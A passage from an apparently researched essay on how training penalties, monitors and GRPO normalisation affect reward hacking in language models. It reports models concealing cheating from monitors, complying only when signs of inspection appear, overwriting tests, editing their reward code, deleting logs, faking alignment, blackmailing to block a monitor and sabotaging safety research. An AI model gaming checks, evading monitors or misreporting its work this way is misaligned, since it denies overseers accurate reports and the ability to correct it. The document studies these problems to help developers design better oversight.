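Hochberg compares the penalty with two alternatives. The first removes the reward for cheating, whether or not the monitor catches it, for instance by making the test files read-only and scoring the agent on tests it never sees. The second keeps the penalty and gives the agent a reward of r for reporting that a task cannot be done. To discourage false reports, the developer checks a share of them and gives no reward for any it finds to be false. The table shows the payoffs in the example when r is 1 and the developer checks 20 percent of reports.

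| Action | Penalty only | Reward withdrawn | Penalty and paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Report, solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Report, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

When cheating earns nothing, concealing it only lowers the agent's reward further, so the agent has no incentive to hide it. Attempts to cheat still decline slowly, because each wasted attempt lowers the reward by just 0.01. In practice, developers can repair only the flaws they know about. If they learn about flaws from the monitor, repairs may also leave in place the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

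Rewarding the agent for reporting an impossible task gives it a better option than cheating. The reward must exceed 0.87, which is what concealed cheating earns on such a task, so it has to be nearly as large as the reward for solving a task. A reward of 0.5 would be more than open cheating earns but less than concealed cheating earns.

The developer also has to check the right share of reports. If it checks 20 percent, the agent works honestly when the chance that a task is unsolvable is below 8 percent, conceals its cheating between 8 and 35 percent, and reports the task above that. Checking only 14 percent eliminates the range in which the agent conceals cheating, because an unsure agent then does better by reporting. Below 14 percent, the agent starts reporting tasks that it would otherwise have attempted, and below 5 percent it reports even those it knows it can solve. The ideal share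 depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which the developer usually doesn't know.

Timing also mattered in Hochberg's simulation of a small neural network that used the same weights for all tasks. When the reward for reports began at the same time as the penalty, 50 of 100 runs still ended in concealed cheating. With Adam, a widely used method for updating weights, all 50 runs did. When the reward was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reports. Hochberg suggests that training on solvable tasks, where reports are false and earn less than honest work, made the network less likely to report at all. By the time reports would have been worthwhile on unsolvable tasks, concealed cheating was already established.

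OpenAI has announced a similar change. According to Hochberg, the company is expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

In a related legal practice called self-reporting, a company tells a regulator about its own violation in return for a lower penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, found that this saves the authorities the cost of detecting those who report, and spares those who report the risk of an uncertain penalty by giving them a certain one. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, added that people who report have no reason to spend money on avoiding detection.

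The parallel is incomplete because people who self-report under the law have already broken a rule, whereas Hochberg's agent reports instead of cheating. Suppose the agent could cheat, admit it and lose a fixed part of the reward. In the example, lost reward and concealment effort reduce the agent's average gain from concealed cheating by 0.12, so it would prefer to admit cheating only if the deduction were below 0.12. The developer would learn about the cheating, but the agent would still keep at least 88 percent of the reward for it.

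Self-reporting also appeals first to violators who are likely to be caught anyway. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, showed that when the chance of being caught varies among violators, the best scheme does not draw reports from everyone, because those who are good at hiding have less reason to report. The same difficulty explains why the payment in Hochberg's model has to be so large.

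### Checking whether cheating has stopped

Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one that developers use neither for training nor for choosing between versions of a model. If the independent monitor catches concealed cheating with a higher probability d′, and the two are otherwise equally accurate, the difference between the shares of episodes they flag is

(d′ − d) × (share of episodes with concealed cheating).

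In the example, d′ is 60 percent, and the two monitors eventually flag 18 and 3 percent of episodes. If the penalty had ended the cheating, both shares would fall to zero. A sample of about 50 episodes would usually reveal the difference, or about 190 if the independent monitor caught only 30 percent of concealed cheating.

The test can miss cheating if the same trick deceives both monitors, and it can give a false alarm if one monitor has more false positives than the other. Even when the alarm is correct, the penalty may not have caused the concealment, which can arise without any monitor. Still, the test gives developers a reason to keep some monitors out of training. Hochberg notes that OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an attempt, because penalties might select for concealment.

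Nobody has tested Hochberg's conditions on the training of a language model. He lists nine published experiments whose results agree with them in a general way, but none measured the costs and detection rates in the formulas. He also reanalysed 266 released training runs in which earlier researchers had penalised coding models based on scores from a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Low probe scores were weak evidence of good behaviour. In 75 of the 119 runs that ended with low scores, the share of programs that passed a visible test was still more than 10 percentage points higher than the share that passed all the tests.

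But these gaps were less common with larger penalties. Gaps above 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 comparable runs with no penalty, 46 of 86 with a penalty weight of 1, 31 of 90 with a weight of 3 and 13 of 90 with a weight of 10. The gaps may include honest mistakes, and the penalty was in place from the start of these runs instead of being added after cheating had appeared. The data therefore don't test the model directly, but they count against the idea that raising a penalty always makes the problem worse.

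### Training against real monitors

The most detailed experiments on how to apply such penalties come from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments that it learned to exploit without being prompted to. It could overwrite the tests for a programming task in the first, agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis in the second, and fill a biography with invented facts in the third. They ran every experiment with ten seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the training data.

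Wong and colleagues compared penalty sizes in the programming environment, where the model earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for passing. They found that the light penalties did not reduce reward hacking at all, and that the model learned to cheat without first learning to evade the monitor.

Their figures suggest why. When cheating began to spread, the model was solving about 35 percent of tasks honestly. Before training, the standard probe caught 51 percent of cheating and flagged about 10 percent of other attempts. The next table shows the average reward calculated from these rates.

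| Penalty weight | Penalty when flagged | Cheating openly | Attempting the task honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

At the two lower weights, open cheating still earns more than honest work, so the model does not need to conceal it. Honest work earns more on average only at the highest weight. Even at that weight, cheating would still earn more on a task the model never solves, where an honest attempt would earn about −0.1.

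Heavier penalties brought a different risk, evasion. Wong and colleagues compared the average penalty early in training with the rest of the reward. When the penalty was relatively large, fewer runs ended in reward hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but the models trained against probes showed somewhat more evasion (a correlation of magnitude 0.24). The second correlation is weak but in the direction Hochberg's first condition predicts.

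Wong and colleagues also compared a fixed deduction, applied whenever the monitor's score passed a threshold, with a graded deduction proportional to the score. The graded deduction suppressed more reward hacking, but with a weight of 2, the model stopped solving the tasks in 40 percent of runs and produced only incorrect answers, which they count as evasion. The graded penalties depended on the monitor's score, not on how much harm each violation does, so the comparison doesn't test marginal deterrence.

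A gentler option is to drop flagged attempts from training without penalising them. With probes, this prevented the most worrying kind of evasion, though some runs still learned to cheat. Dropping attempts doesn't discourage similar behaviour that the monitor misses. Even when Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to remove every successful hack, the model learned to cheat in four of ten runs.

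The kind of error a monitor made mattered more than its accuracy before training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by reversing some correct labels at random. At accuracies of 70 and 90 percent, these monitors did as well as or better than real probes and language-model judges that were at least as accurate before training. If errors are random, every way of cheating has the same chance of detection (D equals d in Hochberg's notation), so concealment gains the agent nothing. Real monitors make systematic errors, so an agent can learn to cheat in the ways they tend to miss.

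Several monitors may also share these errors. After a model trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. The accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same runs. This is a serious problem for Hochberg's test, which assumes that the independent monitor still catches what the first one misses. A second judge of the same general kind may not be independent enough.

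More capable judges lost less accuracy. Easier tasks also helped. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard programming tasks but in only 60 percent of runs on the easy ones. Wong and colleagues combined a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier tasks. This reduced reward hacking in the medical environment to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and also suppressed it in the biography environment. The results come from one small model that did not reason before answering, and from loopholes the researchers already knew about.

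Penalties do not always lead to evasion. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on programming tasks with three seeds. They prepared a monitor before the model learned to cheat. The monitor reduced the reward for suspicious passages, and when it flagged a large part of an answer, it also cancelled the reward for passing the tests. Reward hacking stayed near zero for 720 training steps, twice the original training length, and the model solved more tasks honestly than without the monitor. A simpler probe worked about as well.

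Afterwards, the monitor still recognised nearly all of a set of known hacks. This suggests that the penalty had not taught the model to defeat the monitor, though it doesn't show that the monitor would have caught a new kind of hack. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead trained the model to lower the monitor's score directly, rather than deducting a penalty from its reward, the monitor no longer flagged the same known hacks by the end of training.

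## How does penalising a gradient-trained model differ from deterring a person?

A threat of punishment gives a person a reason to avoid an act without changing the person's aims. A thief who stops stealing because of a new prison sentence may want the money as much as before, and may steal again if legislators repeal the sentence. A training penalty changes the model's policy itself. When a coding agent hard-codes a test and loses reward, the update makes hard-coding less likely next time, even if the model has no information that a penalty exists.

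Punishment changes the people who undergo it, much as a training penalty changes a model. In Hansen's study, drivers who had received a harsher penalty reoffended less. But the law also deters people it never punishes, whereas a training penalty has no direct effect on an action the model never takes.

### When the penalty ends

After training, the weights stay fixed, so the model's restraint doesn't depend on a continuing threat. The developer can switch off the monitor without changing how the model behaves in a given situation.

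Restraint can wear off if training resumes without the penalty. Suppose a policy either complies or commits a violation that earns g more reward, and the violation's current probability is π. A plain policy gradient then pushes towards the violation at an average rate proportional to π(1 − π)g. This push is tiny when π is small, so a violation that has become rare returns slowly. Climbing back to half of all episodes takes about nine times as much training from 1 in 1,000 as from 1 in 100. A thief could change course on the day of the repeal. (The calculation ignores the effect of training on other tasks, which changes the same weights.)

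A policy can also learn to comply only where there are signs of enforcement. Suppose the monitor reads a quarter of the episodes, a violation gains 0.5 and the penalty is 4. If monitored episodes look the same as the rest, the expected penalty is 1 and the violation loses 0.5 on average. But if the agent's tools respond slightly more slowly in monitored episodes, the violation nets −3.5 when the tools are slow and 0.5 when they are fast, so training makes it less likely in slow episodes and more likely in fast ones. The policy could end up committing the violation in three-quarters of all episodes without incurring a penalty.

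A policy can learn to avoid penalised behaviour only when there are signs of inspection, much as people slow down for speed cameras. People know what a camera is for, but the policy can learn this from just the correlation between the sign and the deduction from its reward. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing at random which episodes to inspect, after they have ended.

### Violations that never occur in training

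A language model gives each possible next step a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Raising one logit makes that step more probable and the others less so. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) includes a proof that the average update to the logit of action a is proportional to

π(a) × A(a),

where π(a) is the action's probability and A(a), its advantage, is its expected reward minus the policy's average reward. The next table applies this to a violation that brings no gain, in a policy that otherwise complies.

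| How often the policy commits the violation | Penalty | Average push on its logit | Chance that it never occurs in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of episodes | 1 | −0.25 | About 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | −0.0001 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | −0.1 | 90% |

A penalty of 1,000 for the rarest violation has less effect on average than a penalty of 1 for the most common one. In nine training runs out of ten, the rare violation never occurs in the first 1,000 episodes, so the size of its penalty makes no difference. By contrast, a penalty can deter a person who has only heard of it. Most people have never committed murder, but the sentence for murder can still influence them.

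This matters for the spacing of penalties because a model may rarely attempt the gravest violations early in training. The largest penalties would then be untested, and a low rate of grave violations would not show that the penalties had prevented them. The developer might not learn how the model behaves until a new task made a grave violation more likely.

Penalising a lesser violation also has a different side effect on a policy than on a person. A robber who faces a higher penalty for robbery may switch to whichever crime is now most profitable. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that when an update lowers the logit of one action, it raises the logits of the other actions by the same total amount. Each action's share of that increase is proportional to its current probability, so a single penalty moves the policy towards the other actions it already takes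 most often.

Suppose the coding agent works honestly 60 percent of the time, hard-codes tests in nearly all the rest, and tampers with the grader once in 10,000 episodes. One large update against hard-coding, which lowers its logit by 0.6, raises honest work to 83 percent. Tampering falls to about 1 in 13,000, although the agent has never been penalised for it. But on a task where the agent almost never works honestly, the same update would mostly make other common violations more probable. Tampering could also increase later if the agent tries it and receives more reward than average.

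Developers can make violations common enough to penalise. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with prompts that permitted shortcuts such as printing the expected outputs. With a neutral prompt, only 0.9 percent of 4,000 attempts contained a shortcut. At that rate, about 93 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain no shortcut to penalise.

### How GRPO rescales penalties

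Even when a violation does occur, the training method may discard the size of its penalty. In the standard form of GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the score of each attempt in a group is

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes attempts with positive scores more probable and attempts with negative scores less probable.

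Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth commits a violation, which carries a penalty f, and earns 1 − f. The group mean is 1 − f/8, so the violation's reward is 7f/8 below the mean. The standard deviation is f√7/8. Dividing the violation's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation cancels f, so the violation scores −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 1 million.

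When a group contains one minor and one grave violation, increasing the penalty for the grave one also changes the score of the minor one. In the next table, six attempts earn 1 and the minor violation earns −1.

| Attempt | Score if the grave violation earns −10 | Score if it earns −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Minor violation | −0.10 | 0.37 |
| Grave violation | −2.60 | −2.65 |

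Raising the penalty for the grave violation about a hundredfold barely changes its own score. But the minor violation now has a positive score, so training on this group makes it more probable. The difference between its score and that of honest work has shrunk from 0.55 to 0.006. A developer who widened the gap between the tiers to protect against the grave violation would nearly erase the penalty for the minor one in such groups.

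The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, and such groups can be common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates that they would make up 44 percent of groups of eight attempts on a large collection of mathematics problems.

### Why subtracting the mean is harmless and dividing by the spread is not

Subtracting only the mean gives the minor violation a much larger positive score in the second group. The group mean is about −124, so the minor violation scores 123 and honest work scores 125. Over many groups, however, this boost cancels. It goes to whatever the agent happened to do alongside the grave violation, so each action receives it in proportion to its probability, which leaves the logits unchanged on average. Only the difference of 2 that the developer chose between honest work and the minor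 violation remains.

Bay and Yearick prove the general point by comparing each reward with the average reward of the other attempts in the group, a method known to give the correct average update. Subtracting the mean of the whole group gives the same scores multiplied by a constant, 7/8 for a group of eight, which a developer can offset with slightly larger training steps.

The correction for the standard deviation varies between groups because each group has its own standard deviation. The standard deviation is about 0.66 in a group with seven honest attempts and one minor violation, and about 331 in the group where a grave violation earned −1,000. The same difference of 2 therefore counts about 500 times as much in the first group as in the second, and running more groups doesn't remove the imbalance. *REINFORCE++* (2025) proves that the normalised score is a biased estimate of the true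 advantage for any finite group.

The bias can make the multiplier rule fail. This rule sets a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If tampering gains the agent 0.5 and the monitor catches 5 percent of cases, a penalty of 20 discourages tampering on average when training subtracts only the mean. Under standard GRPO, if one attempt in a group of eight tampers and the others earn equal rewards, the tampering attempt's score is √7 if undetected and −√7 if caught. Since 95 percent of cases go undetected, the average score is about 2.4, and tampering becomes more probable.

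A penalty of 20,000 would give exactly the same result. Training would discourage tampering only if the monitor caught more than half the cases. If four of the eight attempts tampered, the monitor would have to catch about a quarter of them, however large the penalty. When honest attempts also differ in reward, a tampering attempt that escapes detection scores below √7. Dividing by the spread still caps the penalty, because no penalty can produce a score below −√7 in a group of eight.

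These figures are derived, but related work supports the mechanism. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that when models predict random outcomes, dividing by the spread biases the scores in a way that depends on the policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that the division would shift the final policy by up to 0.19 in a task that rewarded varied answers. In the two cases tested, a trained model with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

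Dividing by the group's standard deviation helps with small penalties for rare violations. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting this division shrinks scores nearly threefold in groups of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. For a single violation among eight attempts, the division amplifies penalties below about 3 and shrinks larger ones.

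### Methods that change the normalisation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. They dropped the division because it gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, but dropping it also preserves differences in the size of penalties.

Dr. GRPO corrects a related problem with length. Standard GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. A violation in a 4,000-token attempt therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token that it would in a 400-token attempt.

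*REINFORCE++* proposes normalising across the whole training batch instead of within each group. The same standard deviation then applies to every attempt, so the penalty tiers keep their relative spacing. The cap on the normalised penalty is also higher. A single violation among 1,024 otherwise equal attempts scores about −32, compared with −2.65 in a group of eight. A very large penalty still shrinks every other difference in the batch, so the model learns little else from those attempts.

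Another approach, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), normalises each part of the reward separately before adding the parts together. In a group of two attempts, GRPO gives the same scores for total rewards of 0 and 1 as for 0 and 2. GDPO scores the two cases differently when the 2 comes from satisfying two separate requirements. Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation on a software tool-use task. It matched GDPO on correct tool use but failed to learn the required format, so omitting the division is not always enough.

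To normalise graduated penalties separately, the developer would give each tier its own part of the reward. In the group with one minor and one grave violation, the scores for honest work and the minor violation would then differ by about 3 times the minor tier's weight, whatever the grave tier's weight. (GDPO afterwards rescales all scores in the batch together.) The developer would have to set the spacing between penalties through those weights, because normalisation still cancels the size of a deduction within a tier.

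The push against a violation would also depend on how many attempts in the group contain one. Before weighting, a violation scores −2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight attempts, and −1 if four of the eight contain one. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes this as a way for rare but consistent signals, such as safety violations, to influence training.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested the two orders of calculation with penalty weights that adjust automatically. The developer chooses a target rate for each violation, and the weight rises while the model exceeds the target and falls once it meets it. They show that if the program adds everything up before normalising, the effective weight on violation k is

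λₖ × σₖ / σ,

where λₖ is the intended weight, σₖ is the spread of that violation within the group, and σ is the spread of the combined reward. Because σ includes every penalty, changing one weight alters the effective weight of all the others.

In a simple grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. Combining the rewards before normalising them made their effective weights larger and noisier than intended, and at one point reversed the relative importance of reaching the goal and avoiding lava. In simulated driving, a model trained this way missed its target for staying on the road even when that rule had nearly the maximum weight. Normalising each reward separately raised compliance with the rule from 88.7 to 92.8 percent in real scenes, although the car made less progress. On school mathematics, it raised accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage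 points across three model sizes.

One of the driving conditions resembles a flat penalty. The reward fell to zero if the car caused a collision, left the road, drove in the wrong direction or ignored a traffic light, so after one violation, another brought no further penalty. Training on this reward lowered the share of real scenes without an at-fault collision from 95.3 to 89.7 percent. With separate penalties and automatic weights, the share was 95.7 percent. Marginal deterrence would predict this difference, but the flat penalty may not be the cause, because the share also fell, to about 89 percent, when Girgis and colleagues used a simple weighted sum in which each violation lowered the reward separately.

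### Clipping

Even without the division, a large penalty may not have a large effect, because training programs often limit extreme values. Reward clipping replaces any reward below a floor with the floor. Suppose the coding agent gains 1, 1.5 or 2 from its three ways of cheating, with well-spaced penalties of 4, 6 and 8. When the monitor catches it, its rewards are −3, −4.5 and −6. With a floor of −3, all three rewards become −3, so the effective penalties are 4, 4.5 and 5. Those are the badly spaced penalties under which the agent chose to tamper with the grader on difficult tasks.

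GRPO typically limits changes in probability so that a batch stops pushing a token's probability down once it has fallen by 20 percent. If each batch stopped at that limit, reducing a token from 50 percent to 0.5 percent would take about 21 batches, however large the penalty. Bay and Yearick note that the limit doesn't affect the first update from a new batch, so it matters only when the program reuses the batch for several updates.

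Many programs also clip the length of the whole update. If one very large penalty makes the update too long, the program scales down all of it, including the part that comes from the other attempts.

### Penalty weight in the HACKTRACE experiments

The HACKTRACE experiments show how much the weight of a penalty matters under GRPO. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, for 120 steps with eight attempts at one programming problem per step. The reward was R − λψ, where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is a monitor's score from 0 to 1, and λ is the penalty weight. One monitor read the model's internal activity while it wrote code, and the other read it after the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully.

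Some training sets included problems whose visible tests were wrong, so only a shortcut could pass them. The next table shows results on separate problems with correct tests. Cheating is the share of passing programs that used a shortcut, and the final column is the share of all attempts under the code-writing monitor that passed honestly.

| Penalty weight | Training problems | Cheating, code-writing monitor | Cheating, truthfulness monitor | Honest passes |
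|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Some with wrong tests | 82% | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | Some with wrong tests | 81% | 53% | 10% |
| 1 | Some with wrong tests | 30% | 39% | 23% |
| 10 | Some with wrong tests | 3% | 4% | 27% |
| 2 | All with correct tests | 2% | 16% | 29% |
| 10 | All with correct tests | 5% | 4% | 29% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the failure of weak penalties by comparing rewards. At a penalty weight of 0.5, the code-writing monitor gave passing shortcuts an average score of 0.88, so they still earned a reward of 0.56, while failed attempts earned about −0.08. Cheating therefore remained the best option on a problem that no honest program could pass. Based on the scores measured at a weight of 1, cheating would no longer earn more reward than failing at a weight of about 1.2 for this monitor and 1.9 for the other.

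Those thresholds fit the sharp fall in cheating between weights of 1 and 2. They also fit the higher rate of cheating under the truthfulness monitor at a weight of 2, where the penalty barely exceeds the threshold, although the difference between the monitors is not statistically clear. Under the code-writing monitor, a weight of 10 was no more effective than 2. This is consistent with GRPO being insensitive to the size of large penalties, but a weight of 2 may already have been enough.

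The comparison of rewards doesn't fully explain the results. At a weight of 0.5, the code-writing monitor penalised cheating more heavily than the truthfulness monitor did, yet more cheating remained with it, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. When they continued training at a weight of 1, cheating fell to zero with the code-writing monitor but stayed at about half of passing programs with the truthfulness monitor.

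Heavy penalties can also penalise honest work. Late in the 120-step runs at a weight of 10, with correct tests, the truthfulness monitor deducted an average of 1.99 from honest programs that passed, about twice what they earned for passing. As training continued, empty files rose from 41 percent of the model's attempts at step 120 to 90 percent at step 360, while honest passes fell from 18 to 2 percent. The decline did not occur when Jiang and colleagues retrained this monitor on more complete labels, which suggests that its errors largely caused the decline.

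The useful range of penalty weights can be narrow even without GRPO. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that a simulated robot far exceeded its safety limit with a weight of 1 and never learned its task with a weight of 5.

### Is learned restraint deterrence?

An agent may refrain from an act without responding to any penalty for it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) examined this possibility in an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which two pricing programs learned to keep prices high. The programs used Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices later recovered. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a punishment that made undercutting unprofitable.

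Here, the penalty is a competitor's retaliation, which might deter a price cut that would benefit customers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of pricing programs, then stopped all learning and tested them. A price cut lasting one period was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, as expected if retaliation punishes price cuts. But the best plan available to each program, given how the other would react, would have raised its long-run profit by 17.5 percent on average, so the retaliation was too weak to make undercutting unprofitable in general.

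The programs never found the better plan because they had stopped exploring. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso write that collusion survived because "deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay". During training the programs tried fewer and fewer random prices, and their estimates for unfamiliar situations rested on little or no experience.

Other tests also suggest that the programs had not learned a rule of punishment. Most programs cut prices after a price increase in the same way as after an undercut. When the programs faced an opponent that would cooperate until undercut and then keep prices low permanently, 77 percent undercut it within four periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate training runs, prices fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Punishment rules written by hand worked in the same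 format, so the failure was not due to a limit of the software.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may discourage a simple one-period price cut. Their main runs also used a different stopping rule from the original experiment. When they trained five pairs under the original rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent.

A coding model that never tampers with its grader could be in a similar position. Penalties may have trained it not to tamper, or it may never have tried tampering in a situation where doing so would increase its reward. In the second case, a larger penalty would change nothing until the model sampled that violation. However, the pricing programs stored a separate entry for each of 225 situations, so experience in one did not directly change their estimates in another. A language model uses the same weights in every situation, so a penalty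 for one act may also affect acts it has never tried.

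## Does training on one kind of violation change the others?

Rewarding or penalising one violation can change how often a model commits others, because the same weights produce all of its behaviour. For example, a model rewarded for hard-coding test answers on one task may become more likely to tamper with the grader on another, even if it has never tampered before. In deterrence theory, by contrast, each offence has its own penalty, and a fine for littering affects speeding only if someone is choosing between the two.

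A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. The log-odds of a violation is the logarithm of the chance that the model commits it divided by the chance that it doesn't. If training raises the log-odds of hard-coding by Δ, it changes the log-odds of tampering by roughly

k × Δ,

where k measures how much the two tendencies depend on the same weights. Suppose k is 0.5 and training raises hard-coding from 8 to 92 percent of episodes. Tampering then rises from 1 in 10,000 episodes to about 1 in 870. A penalty works in the same way. If it cuts hard-coding from 50 percent to 1 percent, tampering falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Penalising a common minor violation could therefore restrain a grave one that the model never commits during training, which a penalty for the grave violation cannot do.

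If k is positive, the graver violation can become more common even if it never earns reward. This differs from a bad incentive, where the agent commits the graver violation because it earns more reward, and the developer can correct the problem by widening the spacing between the penalties.

Well-spaced penalties may even contribute to the spread from one kind of violation to another. Under penalties of 4, 6 and 8, the coding agent chose hard-coding over tampering on difficult tasks, which is the effect marginal deterrence is meant to have. But hard-coding still earned more than compliance, so training would reinforce it and could make tampering more likely on other tasks.

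### From minor hacks to serious ones

In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that the models could cheat on. The series began with flattering users and ended with a chance to edit the code that computed the models' reward. According to *Honesty to Subterfuge*, models trained only to be helpful went on to edit their own reward function or alter task checklists to appear more successful. The models edited their reward in well under 1 percent of attempts. Retraining them not to cheat on the early tasks made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

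Serious cheating can also arise without such a series of tasks. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o and o1-preview, which had already undergone ordinary safety training, could cheat after just reflecting on their earlier attempts within a prompt.

A later experiment with GPT-4.1 tested movement between levels of harm more directly. The researchers used a language model to write 8,993 tasks. Each included a description of how the reward would be calculated and a rule forbidding the available hack. In one task, a drone surveying a burnt warehouse earned a point for every hot spot it photographed. It could earn more by lighting fires with its welding torch and then deleting the torch from the log that a compliance program would read.

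The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks in which hacking did only minor harm, using example answers that earned the highest reward. Successful hacking on tasks that required serious harm and had some form of oversight rose from 28 to 78 percent. When the training tasks had no oversight, hacking on tasks that required both serious harm and evading oversight still rose from 23 to 50 percent. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed a smaller increase in the first test and no significant increase in the second.

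Human reviewers judged that 22 of 25 hackable tasks worked as intended. They also confirmed that the two groups of tasks differed in harm, with averages of 2.2 and 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

This is good evidence that training on minor violations can increase serious ones. But every prompt described what the reward depended on, so the model may simply have learned to do whatever would earn the reward, regardless of harm. The training and test tasks also came from the same process and looked alike. And the model learned by imitating example answers, so the experiment does not show what happens when a developer merely leaves a minor violation unpunished.

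### From reward hacking to other misconduct

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a broader effect after training models on programming environments from Anthropic's production training that had known loopholes. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to exploit the loopholes also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

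Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The instructions hinted at possible hacks, such as ending the program before any test ran. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it did so in nearly every attempt by the end of training. They then tested the models for other misconduct. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. In another, it could frame a colleague for a compliance violation to gain a larger role. Misconduct increased in runs where the model had learned to hack, but not in the others. Neither blackmail nor framing had earned the model any reward in training, so badly spaced penalties cannot explain the increase.

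Other experiments have found a narrower effect. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of hackable programming environments. Both models also hacked in environments structured differently from the training ones, but neither became egregiously misaligned.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b in some of the same environments. Its hacking rate on a separate programming test rose from 3 to 38 percent, while egregious misalignment stayed near zero. So there is more consistent evidence that hacking spreads to other hacking than that it spreads to blackmail or sabotage. The experiments used different models and environments, and it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

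Some evidence from models' internal activity suggests that different kinds of misconduct share a cause. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes experiments that changed this activity while a model was answering. Pushing it in a direction associated with reward hacking made the model lie more, and pushing it the other way made the model lie less, though the second effect was smaller.

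Training can also increase one kind of violation with little increase in a similar kind. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised it for answering the same kind of request in plain language. The rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent on the maths versions within 60 training steps, but barely increased on plain requests. Harmful answers rose somewhat for requests rewritten as computer code, which had not appeared in training. Penalising more serious violations may therefore limit the spread from a rewarded minor one, at least to violations similar to those the developer penalises.

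However, if a developer tolerates only minor violations, a model may learn to classify serious violations as minor. Khursheed and colleagues found a similar pattern in models they trained to follow a written set of rules and then rewarded for harmful answers. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, these models first reasoned that the rules did not apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same reward training, did so in 34 percent of its harmful answers.

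### Rewarded violations compared with penalised ones

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) tested whether penalties for one kind of violation affect other kinds. A model could complete each task within the rules, but at least one violation earned more reward than any permitted approach. In one kind of task, the model completed computing jobs and could get more done by exceeding its limit on external requests. In another, it repaired software and could publish an outdated test report. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, either on the task reward alone or on the task reward minus a flat penalty of 1 for any episode in which it broke a rule.

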